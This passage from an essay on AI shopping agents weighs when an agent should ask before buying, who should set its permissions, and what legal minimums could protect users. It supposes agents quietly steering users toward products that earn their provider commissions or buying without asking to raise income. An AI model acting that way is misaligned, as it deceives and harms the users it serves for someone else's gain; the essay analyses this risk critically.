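If the agent doesn't ask, the provider earns $37.50 more, and its users save $17 worth of time but lose $500. Under the rule for when to ask, the agent would ask here, because each question takes about 17 cents' worth of a user's time and prevents an average loss of $5. A provider that considered only its own income would set the agent to buy without asking.

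Commissions could also affect which product an agent recommends. An agent might earn 3 percent on one kettle and nothing on another, and pick the first. The user loses little if the two are equally good, but is harmed if the second is better or cheaper. The user would have great difficulty noticing this, because the agent did the comparing. This doesn't show that OpenAI or Meta steers purchases today. Both companies also have a reason to be careful, since an agent that buys things people don't want will soon lose its users. But that gives them little reason to avoid slightly worse choices that people don't notice.

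Shops have their own interest in which agent a customer uses. Financial Express reports that Amazon blocked Muse soon after its release, citing privacy and security, while steering customers towards its own agent, Alexa. A customer may set up an agent exactly as she likes, then find that the shop allows only its own.

### User settings, defaults and legal limits

Users, developers and legislators would each make different mistakes in setting the amount.

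| Who sets it | Effort for the user | Most likely error | Risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | High at first, then low | Misjudging a task, or never updating an old rule | Low, unless the provider keeps pressing for more permissions |
| The developer | Almost none | One amount for people who want different ones | High where the provider earns more from delegation |
| The law | Low, unless it requires many approvals | Rules that are too blunt or out of date | Low for practices that the law covers |

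Letting users set the amount fits the evidence that people disagree about it. The main drawback is the thinking this requires. Spending one minute on each of the survey's 45 tasks would take 45 minutes, and most people would probably give up well before the end. They would also be making rules for situations they hadn't met yet. It would be easier to set each rule when the task first comes up. The agent could then ask whether to do the same next time.

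Developer defaults require no effort from users, and a developer can learn from millions of people which permissions lead to regret. But most people will probably keep the default, as workers do with their savings plans, so the developer ends up setting the amount for them. A developer could suit individual users better by having the agent start cautiously and offer to do more once a user has approved the same kind of request many times. The agent should also offer to ask for approval more often if, for example, a user returns three purchases in a month, though a provider that earns commissions may be slow to build that feature.

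Law is a poor tool for setting the exact amount, although it is the obvious remedy for that kind of conflict. If a legislature required a separate approval for every purchase, and Daniel's agent made twenty a week, he would spend almost nine hours a year approving them at half a minute each. At $20 an hour, that time is worth about $173. If fifteen of the twenty were groceries, letting him approve those in advance would save him time worth about $130 a year. He would also probably read each request less carefully if he had to approve all twenty. A law that made him compare the products himself would be even worse, because it would be the forced choosing that Sunstein criticised.

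A legal minimum would do more good if it dealt with what users can't see or fix themselves. It could require an agent to disclose any commission before recommending a product, and forbid a provider from expanding an agent's permissions without the user's consent. It could also let people cancel those permissions at any time and take their records elsewhere. These rules would leave Daniel to decide how much to delegate, and he would hardly notice most of them on an ordinary day.

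Such a minimum matters most to people with little time or money. Cosmos Institute expects people who are used to weighing their decisions to treat choice engines as tools, and others to hand over their judgment. The quality of people's agents may also differ, and Wheeler and colleagues cite negotiation experiments in which consumers who used weaker models could end up with systematically worse deals. A retired engineer with a good agent and a free afternoon can write his own rules, while a nurse coming off a night shift with a cheaper agent will probably take the default.
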